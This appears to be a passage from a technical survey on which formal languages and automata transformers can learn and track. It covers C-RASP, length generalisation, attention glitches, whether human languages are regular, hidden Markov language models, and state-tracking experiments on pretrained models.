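If a transformer can express an automaton but learns a version that fails on longer strings, a theory of what transformers can express is the wrong tool for predicting errors. C-RASP, the language based on counting, is a better one. Each line of a program either counts the positions so far that have some property, or compares, adds or logically combines earlier results. A C-RASP program for strings that repeat ab any number of times looks like this:

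```
A      = number of a's so far
B      = number of b's so far
bad    = (B > A) or (A > B + 1)
E      = number of positions so far where bad is true
accept = (A = B) and (E = 0)
```

On the string abba it runs as follows:

| After reading | a | ab | abb | abba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| bad | no | no | yes | no |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| accept | no | yes | no | no |

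The counts of a's and b's are equal at the end, but E still shows that something went wrong earlier. Each count corresponds to an attention head spreading its attention evenly over the earlier positions, which heads do easily.

The language cannot express whether a count is odd, so it cannot express parity. It also cannot pick out the most recent position with some property, because every count treats the earlier positions alike. These two missing operations are exactly what the parts Krohn and Rhodes used, modular counters and memory units, provide. The constant-depth shortcuts for solvable automata use both, which probably explains much of why they fail on longer strings.

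The link to length generalisation started as a theorem about an idealised learner. At each training length, the learner picks the simplest transformer that fits every string up to that length. Transformers count as simpler if their interactions are local and do not depend on absolute position. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then beyond some training length the chosen transformer is also correct on longer test strings. The theorem does not give that training length, and ordinary training does not follow this procedure, so the prediction needed testing.

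Yang and colleagues proved that the regular languages in C-RASP are exactly those that can be built by chaining and combining bracket languages of limited depth. They also gave an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language is in C-RASP. The answer can be hard to guess. For example, the language of strings made of the blocks ab and bbaa has an automaton much like that of the language made of the blocks ab and aabb, but only the first language is in C-RASP.

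A running balance of a's minus b's doesn't always show the position within a block, and counting how often each balance has occurred resolves the ambiguity only in the first language. There, a balance of −1 can mean that the string has just begun the block bbaa or that it has one letter of the block left. The counts distinguish these cases because each completed bbaa reaches −1 twice and −2 once, while the block ab reaches neither. In the second language, a balance of 1 can mean that a block has just begun or that aabb has one letter left. The block ab also reaches 1, and the counts come out the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the program would need to know the previous balance.

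For the experiments, Yang and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the automaton's state after each symbol:

| Languages | Trained on strings up to | Tested on strings up to | In C-RASP | Outside C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 varied regular languages | 50 symbols | 500 symbols | Near-perfect accuracy well beyond the training lengths | Accuracy collapses soon after the training lengths |
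| 50 languages with deeper nesting | 200 symbols | 500 symbols | The same | The same |

The networks trained on languages outside C-RASP did learn the task at the training lengths. Yang and colleagues kept only runs with 100% accuracy at those lengths, and tried up to 1,000 random starting points per language to find five such runs. Training on ten times as much data did not change the pattern. An earlier study by Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell had suggested that transformers fail on a wider range of languages, but it tested only three of the languages on which the two accounts disagree, so the newer result seems more reliable.

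The set-up was simpler than any real language model, though. The transformers had no information about position apart from the rule that each symbol can attend only to earlier ones. The researchers also put a separator after every symbol and had the network predict the state there, so that it could not read the latest symbol directly. Real models do have position information, which changes which languages they can handle at new lengths. Strings consisting of an even number of a's lie outside plain C-RASP, yet Huang and colleagues' transformer handled them at new lengths by checking whether the position was even. An extended version of C-RASP covers such cases, but there is not yet an equivalent decision algorithm for it. Yang and colleagues did not test large language models because, they said, the results would depend heavily on the prompt and the training data.

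Large models can also write out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought. In principle this removes the TC0 limit, because each new token adds another pass through the network. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) proved in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that the gain largely disappears if one also requires length generalisation. With a fixed alphabet, any task whose chain of thought fits the extended C-RASP is still in TC0. The five-cups problem would then remain out of reach at arbitrary lengths, even with the steps written out. The barrier goes away if the number of symbols can grow with the problem, so that every item gets its own label, and if the written steps record changes instead of values.

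### Flip-flops and sporadic errors

The memory unit deserves a closer look, because it is about the simplest thing a transformer does imperfectly. In 2023 the five researchers behind the work on shortcuts turned it into a test in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. A string consists of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" has no effect, and "read" must repeat the last bit written. In the string

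write 1, ignore 0, write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read 0

the final bit has to be 0, because the last write stored a 0. Apart from a little bookkeeping about whose turn it is, the automaton has only to remember one bit.

Transformers almost always get this task right, but they return the wrong bit on scattered strings. The researchers called these failures attention glitches and described them as a long tail of sporadic errors. Regularisation techniques, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, removed only some of them.

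The way attention works suggests one reason. To answer a read, a head has to put nearly all its weight on the latest write. If its score for that position is 10 higher than for every other position, softmax gives it about 98% of the weight when there are 500 other positions, but only about 18% when there are 100,000. The gap in scores would therefore have to grow with the length of the string. Earlier writes also draw weight away from the latest one because they look just like it. A recurrent network avoids this problem because a new write can overwrite the old bit.

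Much of what language models do with a document or a program also involves copying the latest value of something. The researchers therefore suggested that attention glitches cause some closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model contradicts information in its own prompt. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. A test would have to start from real hallucinations, find the attention heads that should have retrieved the right information, and check whether sharpening their attention corrects the answer.

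Kraus and colleagues provide the nearest evidence. They asked pretrained models for the final value of a variable that a program had assigned several times. Adding comments that recorded each change of value could lead a model to the correct answer. The comments let the model compare counts instead of looking for the latest assignment, so the improvement fits the idea that large models find "most recent" questions hard for the same reason as small ones. But the comments also made the prompt clearer, which could help for other reasons. The result doesn't show how many hallucinations come from this difficulty.

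### Learning the probabilities

All these results are about getting a state or a symbol right. A language model also has to get the probabilities right, and how hard that is depends on a different set of properties. In *What Languages Are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) trained transformers and recurrent networks on strings from random probabilistic automata and measured how far each network's distribution was from the automaton's. The rank of the automaton's logits and the expected length of its strings were strong predictors of difficulty for both kinds of network.

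The rank is the number of independent rows in a table with one row per state, where each row lists the logits of the next symbol. If every row is a weighted sum of the same two rows, the rank is 2, even if the automaton has 500 states. A network's last layer multiplies a vector of, say, 64 numbers by a fixed matrix to get the logits, which limits how many independent rows the network can produce. If an automaton's rank exceeds that limit, the network cannot match it exactly, no matter how well the other layers follow its states. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty by itself. Researchers can also estimate rank for large models, where it bears on whether one could extract an automaton from them.

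The expected length of a string depends on how likely the automaton is to stop at each step. A one-state automaton that stops with probability ½ produces one symbol on average, and one that stops with probability 1/100 produces 99. Length probably affects the results partly because of how the researchers measured the gap between distributions. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up over the symbols of a string, so a network that makes the same small error at every symbol scores about twice as badly on strings that are twice as long.

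## How far is ordinary text from a regular language?

Every network in those experiments learned from strings that an automaton had produced or labelled, whereas ordinary text is written by people. Linguists have argued since the 1950s over whether any finite automaton could produce all the sentences of a human language and no other strings. If none could, results on regular languages might seem a poor guide to how language models work.

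### Nested and crossing dependencies

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that English is not regular. He started from words that depend on each other at a distance. "If" pairs with "then" and "either" pairs with "or", and a whole sentence can stand between the two members of a pair, including a sentence that contains another pair:

*If either the train is late or the bus is full, then we will walk.*

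The closing words come in the reverse order of the opening words. With m nested pairs, there are 2^m possible sequences of opening words, and each needs a different sequence of closing words. Each opening sequence therefore needs its own state under the Myhill–Nerode test. Ten levels of nesting take at least 1,024 states, and no finite number of states is enough for every depth. English speakers often leave out "then", but Chomsky had other examples, such as the agreement between "man" and "is" in "the man who said that … is arriving today".

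Chomsky argued that part of English is not regular and concluded rather quickly that English as a whole is not. But a regular language can contain a non-regular one. For example, the set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, and it contains the non-regular set of strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's.

Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, avoided this problem in a proof about Swiss German. He wanted a stronger result, namely that the language is not even context-free. A machine can recognise a context-free language with finitely many states and a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item added last. Every regular language is also context-free, so a language that is not context-free cannot be regular either. Shieber's evidence came from subordinate clauses like this one, which means "we let the children help Hans paint the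 house":

| mer | d'chind | em Hans | es huus | lönd | hälfe | aastriiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | the children (accusative) | Hans (dative) | the house (accusative) | let | help | paint |

In Swiss German, "let" takes an accusative object and "help" takes a dative one. The verbs come in the same order as their objects, so the dependencies cross. A stack would return the last object first, which is the wrong order.

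Shieber then considered only clauses that fit a regular pattern: any number of "the children", any number of "Hans", some fixed words, any number of "let" and any number of "help", in that order. Clauses with other word orders don't fit the pattern, so they don't affect the argument. In the grammatical clauses that do fit, "let" appears as many times as "the children", and "help" as many times as "Hans". Strings with two crossing counts of this kind do not form a context-free language. But the strings shared by a context-free language and a regular pattern always form a context-free language, so Swiss German cannot be context-free.

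The data came from four native speakers, who judged 62 clauses and agreed on nearly all of them. The premise that the grammar sets no limit on the number of verbs is more debatable. Shieber acknowledged that judgements weaken when embedding goes much beyond three levels.

Regular languages describe sounds and words much better than they describe sentences. Most rules of phonology (how sounds combine) and morphology (how words are built) are regular. For example, the English plural ending sounds different in "cats", "dogs" and "buses", but an automaton can choose the right form by remembering only the last sound of the noun. One exception is word formation in Bambara, a West African language, which *Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) cites as further evidence that human languages go beyond the context-free class.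 The paper describes a common hypothesis that human languages belong to a slightly larger class, called mildly context-sensitive, which allows limited crossing.

### How deeply people nest clauses

Both proofs need unlimited nesting depth, but people don't nest clauses very deeply. A clause is centre-embedded when it has material from the surrounding clause on both sides. Karlsson (2007), in *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, analysed 119 examples of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. The deepest examples in writing had three levels, and speech had practically no multiple centre-embedding. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016) used a parser that stores unfinished parts of a sentence on a stack. In most of the languages tested, a stack of depth three was enough for 99% of the words.

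A larger study, *On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019), seems to contradict this. It parsed Wikipedia and news text in 17 languages and found no sharp limit on how deeply clauses are embedded. However, it did not separate centre-embedding from embedding at the end of a clause, and only centre-embedding requires memory that grows with depth. In "the cat that chased the rat that ate the cheese that…", an automaton can return to the same state at each "that", because nothing earlier remains unfinished. Some of the study's deepest examples also came from garbled text, such as badly processed tables.

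Chomsky and Shieber both anticipated the argument that nesting has limited depth. Chomsky accepted that a limit would make a finite-state grammar possible, since even a list of sentences is one, but thought it would be too complex to be of much use. Shieber answered "Down this path lies tyranny", because the same reasoning would make every human language regular, and even finite. These are good reasons for a linguist to ignore the limit when describing what speakers know. They carry less weight for language models, which learn from what people wrote. Chomsky's objection about complexity still matters, but whether it holds depends on how the grammar is written.

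### Brackets of limited depth

Brackets give a simple version of the problem. Suppose there are k types of bracket and at most m can be open at once. To know which closing bracket may come next, now and later, a machine has to store the list of open brackets in order. There is one empty list, k lists of length one, k² of length two, and so on, which gives

1 + k + k² + … + k^m = (k^(m+1) − 1) / (k − 1)

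states for k > 1, plus a garbage state. The number is finite, so the language is regular. With two types and a depth of three, there are only 15 lists, but with 100,000 types, roughly one per word of a large vocabulary, there are about 10^15.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, showed that a recurrent network doesn't need a separate unit for each state. Their network divides its vector into m slots, one for each bracket that can be open, and writes each bracket type as a binary code. An opening bracket writes its code into the first empty slot, and a closing bracket clears the last filled one. For an LSTM, this takes 3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

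| Bracket types | Maximum depth | Lists of open brackets | Hidden units in the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,111 | 33 |
| 10 | 10 | 11,111,111,111 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 3 | about 10^15 | 150 |

The saving is possible because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of bits. Seventeen bits are enough to identify any of 100,000 types, so three slots take 51 bits, which have about 2 × 10^15 combinations. Hewitt and colleagues also proved that any method that reads symbols one at a time needs at least this much memory, up to a constant factor.

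An automaton should therefore count as small if it has a short description, even if it has an enormous number of states. This is possible when its states are built from parts and its transitions change those parts in a simple way. For example, "a stack with three slots" can describe a machine whose full table would have 10^15 rows, too many for anyone to read. L\*, which finds states one at a time, would never finish learning such a machine, however simple its rule.

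A transformer can use even less memory per token, because it can look back at the string. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) proved in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that two layers are enough. The first layer counts opening and closing brackets to find the depth at each position. The second finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one that has to close next. In the string `( [ ]`, the depths are 1, 2 and 1. The latest opening bracket at depth 1 is round, so the next closing bracket must also be round. The vector for each token needs only enough numbers to identify a bracket type, whatever the maximum depth, but those numbers must be more precise for longer strings.

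The networks that Yao and colleagues trained were nearly perfect on longer strings when each position was encoded as a single number, the position divided by a fixed maximum length. With two standard position encodings, the networks generalised badly. Researchers have since trained language models on brackets before text, but the proofs cover only what a network can represent, not what it learns from English.

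With a few extra assumptions, the same two-layer construction works for unlimited depth, where the language is no longer regular. Whether a language is regular is a poor predictor of how hard it is for transformers. C-RASP can express the non-regular language of a's followed by an equal number of b's, because it can compare two counts and check that no a follows a b, but it cannot express parity, a regular language that needs only a two-state automaton.

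Transformers can also fail at new lengths on languages that are not regular. Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained transformers to recognise strings that consist of the same sequence twice, a simple pattern related to the crossing pattern in Swiss German. Accuracy was 99.5% when the repeated sequence had up to 11 symbols, as in training, but 51.3% when it had 12, where guessing would give 50%. An LSTM was still 95.7% accurate at 12. The transformers used one of the standard position encodings that had generalised badly in the bracket experiments, so the architecture may not be the only cause.

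### The context-window argument

A much quicker way to turn a language model into a finite automaton is to make every possible context window a state. When a new token arrives, the machine drops the oldest token from the window, adds the new one, and moves to the state for the resulting window. The transition has the same probability that the model gives the new token, so this probabilistic automaton matches the model exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, it has 50,000^1,000 states, or about 10^4,699.

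Recurrent networks have no window, but computers store each number in a network's hidden state with a fixed number of bits. Hewitt and colleagues point out that d numbers with p bits each can take only 2^(dp) combinations of values, so a recurrent network run on a real computer is also a finite automaton.

This equivalence holds for every model with the same vocabulary and window, including an untrained one with random weights, so it can't explain why one such model behaves differently from another. It also doesn't help predict what a model will do on a new text. No corpus could contain more than a tiny fraction of the possible windows, and the automaton has no rule that connects those windows to the rest. Someone who wanted to fill in a missing row of the table would have to run the model.

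An explanation would have to merge windows that the model treats alike. Exact merging would probably combine few of them, because two different windows will rarely lead to identical probabilities for every continuation. In practice, a compact machine has to be approximate, and experiments are needed to find out how much accuracy it would lose.

### Finite-state models trained on text

The oldest evidence comes from n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it. A 5-gram model is a finite automaton whose state is the last four words. Chomsky objected to these models as well. He pointed out that perhaps no two neighbouring words in his invented sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" had ever occurred together. A model based on counts of word sequences would then have no basis for rating the sentence as more likely than the same words in reverse.

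He also described a small automaton that no n-gram model can match. Its strings include an a followed by any number of b's and another a, or a c followed by any number of b's and another c. The automaton needs only three states to track which letter came first, but an n-gram model cannot use that letter once n − 1 b's follow it.

A hidden Markov model can handle both examples. It can learn that adjectives tend to precede nouns without having seen "green ideas", because its states can stand for categories instead of particular words. It can also keep information in its state for as long as necessary.

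The usual measure of how well such models predict text is perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 100 equally likely words. Chiu and Rush (2020), in *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states on Penn Treebank, a small corpus of news text, and WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. With that many states, there are about a billion possible transitions at each step. They made the computation feasible by allowing only 256 of the states to produce any given word, which left at most 65,536 transitions to consider. Their test results were:

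| Model | What it carries forward | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gram model | Last four words | 141.2 | 234.3 |
| Hidden Markov model | One of 32,768 states | 116.0 | 158.2 |
| Small LSTM | Vectors | 88.8 | 117.5 |
| Larger, carefully tuned LSTM | Vectors | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The hidden Markov model was much better than earlier ones, including a 900-state model with a perplexity of 284.6 on Penn Treebank's validation text. But it was still clearly worse than the small LSTM, which had about a third as many parameters. Transformers widened the gap. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a perplexity of about 36 on Penn Treebank and 18 on WikiText-2 without training on either, although it was trained on far more text than the models in the table.

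Adding states to a hidden Markov model lowers its perplexity, but slowly. *Dynamic Programming in Rank Space* (2022) introduced a faster way to train large hidden Markov models and reached a perplexity of 126.4 on Penn Treebank. This is worse than Chiu and Rush's result, but unlike theirs, the method did not rely on sorting the words into clusters beforehand. In a version of the experiment that used less compute, going from 4,096 states to 32,768 lowered the perplexity only from 139.1 to 131.1.

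Some of the difficulty comes from training. *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits by Latent Variable Distillation* (Liu, Zhang and Van den Broeck, 2022) reports that hidden Markov models trained on WikiText-2 from random starting values stopped improving as they grew. They kept improving when BERT's internal vectors supplied an initial guess about the hidden states. Other researchers have trained hidden Markov models to imitate large language models directly. A better automaton of the same size may therefore exist even when ordinary training gives a poor result.

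A hidden Markov model also has a memory limit that training can't remove. The past affects the future only through the current state, and 32,768 states can carry at most 15 bits of information. Identifying one word in WikiText-2's vocabulary of about 33,000 takes slightly more than 15 bits. If the model used its whole memory to store one arbitrary word from earlier in the article, it would have no room left for the topic or the grammar of the current sentence.

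The n-gram models have many states, but what they learn about one state doesn't carry over to others. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) compared a 5-gram model with 1.74 billion parameters to recurrent networks trained on the same data. The 5-gram model had a perplexity of 66.9. A recurrent network with 16.4 million parameters, less than 1% as many, reached 60.8, and one with 541 million reached 42.4. Strictly speaking, a recurrent network is also a finite automaton, so having finitely many states can't explain the 5-gram model's higher perplexity. The recurrent networks probably do better because their states are built from parts, so what they learn about one context also applies to similar ones.

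### What else is different about text

Even a regular language that fitted English well would be very different from those in most experiments, which usually have two or three symbols that each appear thousands of times in training. *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models* (2018) lists 10,000 distinct words for Penn Treebank and 267,000 for WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles. Many of those words are rare, so a network has to learn how each one changes the state from only a few examples. A network that fails to track a state in text may have the right mechanism but not have learned how one of the words changes the state.

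Text also has no clear line between permitted and forbidden continuations. An odd word is only improbable, whereas a misplaced bracket in a formal language is an error. Because a softmax gives every token some probability, Hewitt and colleagues had to set a threshold to define the language a network generates, and they counted a string only if every token in it had at least that probability. A different threshold can give a different language, so there may be no single regular language to compare with a text-trained model. Tracking state can also matter less to the training loss on text. If tracking some state lowers the loss by one bit on one token in 10,000, the average loss falls by only 0.0001 bits per token, whereas a network trained on parity can't do its task at all without the state.

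A more serious difference is that ordinary text has many things to track at once. A page of a novel has a tense, a narrator, perhaps an open quotation, and characters who are in different places and know different things. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts have 2^20, or about a million, combinations, and an automaton for the whole page would need a state for each. It would be more realistic to look for several small automata, each describing one aspect of the text. But the model may not keep those aspects separate in its residual stream, and the experiments on parity or permutations don't show whether it does, because those networks had only one state to track.

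Finally, nobody knows the correct automaton for English, or whether there is one, so researchers have no correct answers to check their findings against and no hypothesis about which states to look for. They can get both by putting a small system with known rules into a prompt, such as a list of swaps described in plain English. The model then has to apply what it learned from ordinary text to rather unusual text.

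## Do pretrained language models track state as small trained models do?

Researchers can test a pretrained language model on a list of swaps, which is the same problem as the three cups used with small networks and has a known answer after every step. They can put the list in a prompt, or they can first fine-tune the model, which means training it further on many solved examples. Pretrained models do much better on permutations after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether they could track state beforehand.

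### Two mechanisms for permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 permutations each, for three objects and for five, and trained models to give the arrangement after every permutation. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. They also used larger Pythia models and GPT-2, and trained copies of both from random weights.

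The researchers worked out in advance what several possible algorithms would look like inside a network. A model could follow the sequence step by step, one permutation per layer, or use an associative scan, which would combine all 100 permutations in seven rounds. For three objects, counting would also work.

To tell these apart, Li and colleagues ran the model on a sequence whose first permutation they had changed, which changes the final arrangement. At one layer, they replaced the activity at the first few positions with the activity from the original run and checked whether the original answer came back. In a scan, information about the first permutation is in the product of the first two permutations, at position 2, after one round, and in the product of the first four, at position 4, after two rounds. The number of positions they have to restore should therefore double with each round.

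The models showed this pattern with both three and five objects. The share of states that a probe could recover also grew roughly exponentially with depth. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. They also found no model that solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers, even with three objects, where that is possible.

Some models began with a partial shortcut, working out in their early layers whether the current arrangement was even or odd. This ruled out half of the possibilities, and the models then used a scan for the rest. A permutation is even or odd depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it, and the current arrangement is odd if an odd number of the permutations so far were odd. In one such model for three objects, an attention head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with at most 3% for any head in a scan-only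 model on the same task.

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, though the scan-only models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than the others. In the models that computed the even-or-odd part before scanning, that part stayed correct on longer sequences than the full arrangement did, so the scan failed first.

Which mechanism a model learned depended mainly on its architecture and its starting weights:

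| Model before training on permutations | Mechanism it learned |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or with random weights | About half of the models learned each |
| Pythia, pretrained | Usually the scan alone |
| Pythia, random weights | Usually parity, then a scan |
| Either model, first trained on artificial documents with "topics" | Always the scan alone |
| Either model, first trained to predict parity | Parity, then a scan |

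Size made little difference, but the order of the training examples could be enough to change the result.

### Does fine-tuning create the mechanism?

Li and colleagues trained their models on 900,000 labelled sequences for 20 epochs. That is enough training to build a mechanism from scratch, since models that started from random weights ended up with the same two mechanisms. Finding a scan after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the pretrained model used one on ordinary text.

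Pretraining moved Pythia towards the scan, but so did the artificial documents, which contained nothing to track. Their "words" were the six permutations of three objects, drawn at random with frequencies that depended on a document's topics. Whatever Pythia gained from text could be equally general. Li and colleagues suggest that models may reuse existing circuits when they learn a related task, but leave open whether the mechanisms they found also operate on situations described in natural language.

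The labels are another reason for doubt. Each model received the complete arrangement as a training target after every permutation, which ordinary text almost never provides. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, made the task more like real training data by turning it into Python sessions:

```
a, b, c = 1, 2, 3
a, b = b, a
b, c = c, b
print(b)    # prints 3
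```

The model learns by predicting the next token, and a print statement reveals only part of the state. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, on sessions with five variables and 64 commands. When the commands were single swaps, accuracy fell as prints went from one after every command to one after every four. When each command rearranged all five variables, the model did not learn the task. A scan that forms only when every step is labeled seems unlikely to form during pretraining.

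Models can also be tested without any fine-tuning. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts problems by the kind of update they contain:

| What an update does | Example | Four commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets a variable once and for all | `let x = 4` | Strong |
| Replaces the old value | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | Strong |
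| Computes the new value from the old one | `x = x + 5` | Fall to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Exchanges the values of two variables | `x, y = y, x` | Fall to chance on inputs of 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The levels follow Krohn and Rhodes's decomposition. Automata at the second level need memory units, those at the third also need modular counters, and the fourth level covers every finite automaton, including the one for five cups. The commercial models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Models of this kind can write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their success on shorter inputs is weak evidence of what they can do in a single pass.

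Results from two open models with 7 billion parameters, which chose among five possible answers, are more informative here. The models did well on the first level and reached about 90% on the second, with accuracy falling as the sequences grew. On swaps, they performed at chance at every length, even with the best of six prompt formats. Fine-tuning can give a much smaller model a scan, but these pretrained models showed no sign of already having one.

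### Recurrent networks on code

Siems and colleagues also trained new models of 280 million parameters on their Python sessions, which had up to 64 commands and a print at least every eight. They then tested the models on sessions with 128 commands and a print only every 16. The transformer failed, and only one of the two versions of DeltaNet, a recurrent network with a linear update, succeeded in all five training runs.

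The versions differ in a number β, which controls how strongly an update changes what is in memory. Suppose the memory holds the values x and y, and the update acts on the difference between them. The new values are

x − β(x − y)/2 and y + β(x − y)/2.

With β = 1, both values become (x + y)/2, so the network loses the information about which was which. With β = 2, the values swap. The version that failed could not raise β above 1. In the version that succeeded, a single head in layer 12 kept β close to 2 for most tokens. Lowering that head's β range reduced accuracy, but doing the same to any other head in the layer made no difference. This mechanism is the closest to an automaton in these experiments, because the network carries a state forward and each command changes it.

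Gated DeltaNet, a related network, gave a similar result when trained on StateBench. After training on sequences of up to 256 updates, it stayed accurate at 64,000 updates on the first three levels. On swaps, the version with the wider range of β stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Transformers did not fully learn the swaps even at the training lengths.

Real programs add a difficulty that neither experiment includes. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below ½, a reader cannot know the new state and has to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After each piece of evidence, the reader rules out some states and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Rescaling is not linear, so a linear network has to postpone it until the output. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences in which the unscaled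 numbers halve in every round. After 150 rounds, they are too small to be distinguished from zero in a standard 32-bit format. The argument covers the two most natural ways of storing the probabilities, and the researchers did not test it on real code.

### C-RASP's predictions for pretrained models

Swaps are hard for any transformer, but C-RASP, the language based on counting, also predicts failures on much simpler tasks. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models on some of these tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find a symbol in a string and return its neighbour. For example, in `b k 7 m k 2 p`, the symbol to the right of the first k is 7, and the one to the right of the last k is 2. The other tasks were to copy a string forwards or backwards.

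According to the theory, a transformer can learn to find the first k in a way that works at new lengths, but not the last k. Finding the last k is essentially the flip-flop task. Copying should work at new lengths only if no symbol repeats, because a repeated symbol doesn't identify a unique place in the string. Direction should make no difference. A finite automaton can't copy strings of arbitrary length, so the copying tasks test C-RASP's predictions, not regular languages as such.

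| Task | Predicted to work at new lengths | Llama and Qwen models, from a prompt, up to 50 symbols | GPT-2, fine-tuned on up to 100 symbols, tested on 101 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour of a symbol that occurs once | Yes | Good to the right, worse to the left | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the first occurrence | Yes | Poor | Perfect |
| Neighbour of the last occurrence | No | Poor | Accuracy drops |
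| Copying without repeats | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
| Copying with repeats | No | Nearly perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy drops |

The prompt results don't match the theory well. Models had trouble finding the first occurrence, which should be easy according to the theory, and had almost no trouble copying strings with repeats. Some of this mismatch probably reflects what is common in text. Learning to predict text constantly trains induction circuits, which retrieve the token after an earlier occurrence. Retrieving the token before it takes a mirror-image circuit, which was weaker in the pretrained models. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying and hardly affected backward copying, and removing the mirror-image heads did the reverse.

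Strings of 50 symbols may be too short to expose the predicted limit. Veitsman and colleagues therefore asked the models to copy about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Almost all mistakes began at tokens that had more than one successor in the passage, where the theory predicts them. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, perhaps because the meaning helped them track their position in the text. The limit may therefore matter more for identifiers and other meaningless strings than for prose.

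The fine-tuned GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, matched the theory on every task. Fine-tuning removed the difference between left and right, which must therefore have come from pretraining, but the limits on length remained. Fine-tuning on short strings could conceivably have replaced a more general solution that GPT-2 already had, though the copying errors in models without fine-tuning make this less likely. GPT-2 is also only one fairly small model, and a model trained on very long contexts may seldom receive an input longer than those it was trained on.

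### Learning a language from examples in the prompt

In all these tasks, the rules are fixed or stated. A harder test is in-context learning, where a model sees strings from an unfamiliar language and has to infer the rules from the prompt alone. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found that transformers can beat recurrent networks at this on some regular languages, despite transformers' theoretical limits.

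*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of learning in 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. It measures how reliably a model gives a valid string a lower loss than an invalid one that differs by a single edit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, the average ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen models to 0.59 for Llama-3. Fine-tuning usually scored higher when both methods had the same number of examples.

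The choice of symbols also mattered. Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced its digits with Latin letters or with tokens the model had rarely seen in pretraining. Fine-tuning still worked well, while in-context learning was worst with the rare tokens. Renaming an automaton's symbols doesn't change how it works, so a model that had inferred the automaton and could apply it to any symbols should not be affected. Prompt format had a similar effect in StateBench, where some small models were nearly perfect on a sequence in one format but close to chance when the same sequence was written as changes to spreadsheet cells.

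The grammar that Ghosh and colleagues print generates a regular language, although they describe their languages as context-free and write that regular languages still need a separate study. No rule in the grammar can lead back to itself, so it produces a finite number of strings, about 34 billion, and every finite language is regular. But the grammar was not designed to test whether a model tracks a small set of states.

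Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*. They gave Qwen and Llama models sequences of up to 2,048 symbols from hidden Markov models with as many as 64 states, in 234 settings. As the sequence grew, the language models' predictions often approached those of an algorithm given the true probabilities, which inferred the most likely hidden states. The language models also did better than the standard methods for fitting a hidden Markov model to data.

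The language models came closest to the optimum when the source was fairly predictable and "mixed" quickly, meaning its current state soon stopped affecting later ones. The researchers controlled mixing with a number λ, the factor by which that influence shrinks at each step. About 0.1% of the influence remains after ten steps with λ = 0.5, and 37% remains after 100 with λ = 0.99. If the source mixes quickly, a predictor that uses only the last symbol can do nearly as well as one that infers the hidden state from the whole sequence, so the models did best where they least needed to track state. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing language models with n-gram predictors, which have no access to the automaton's state.

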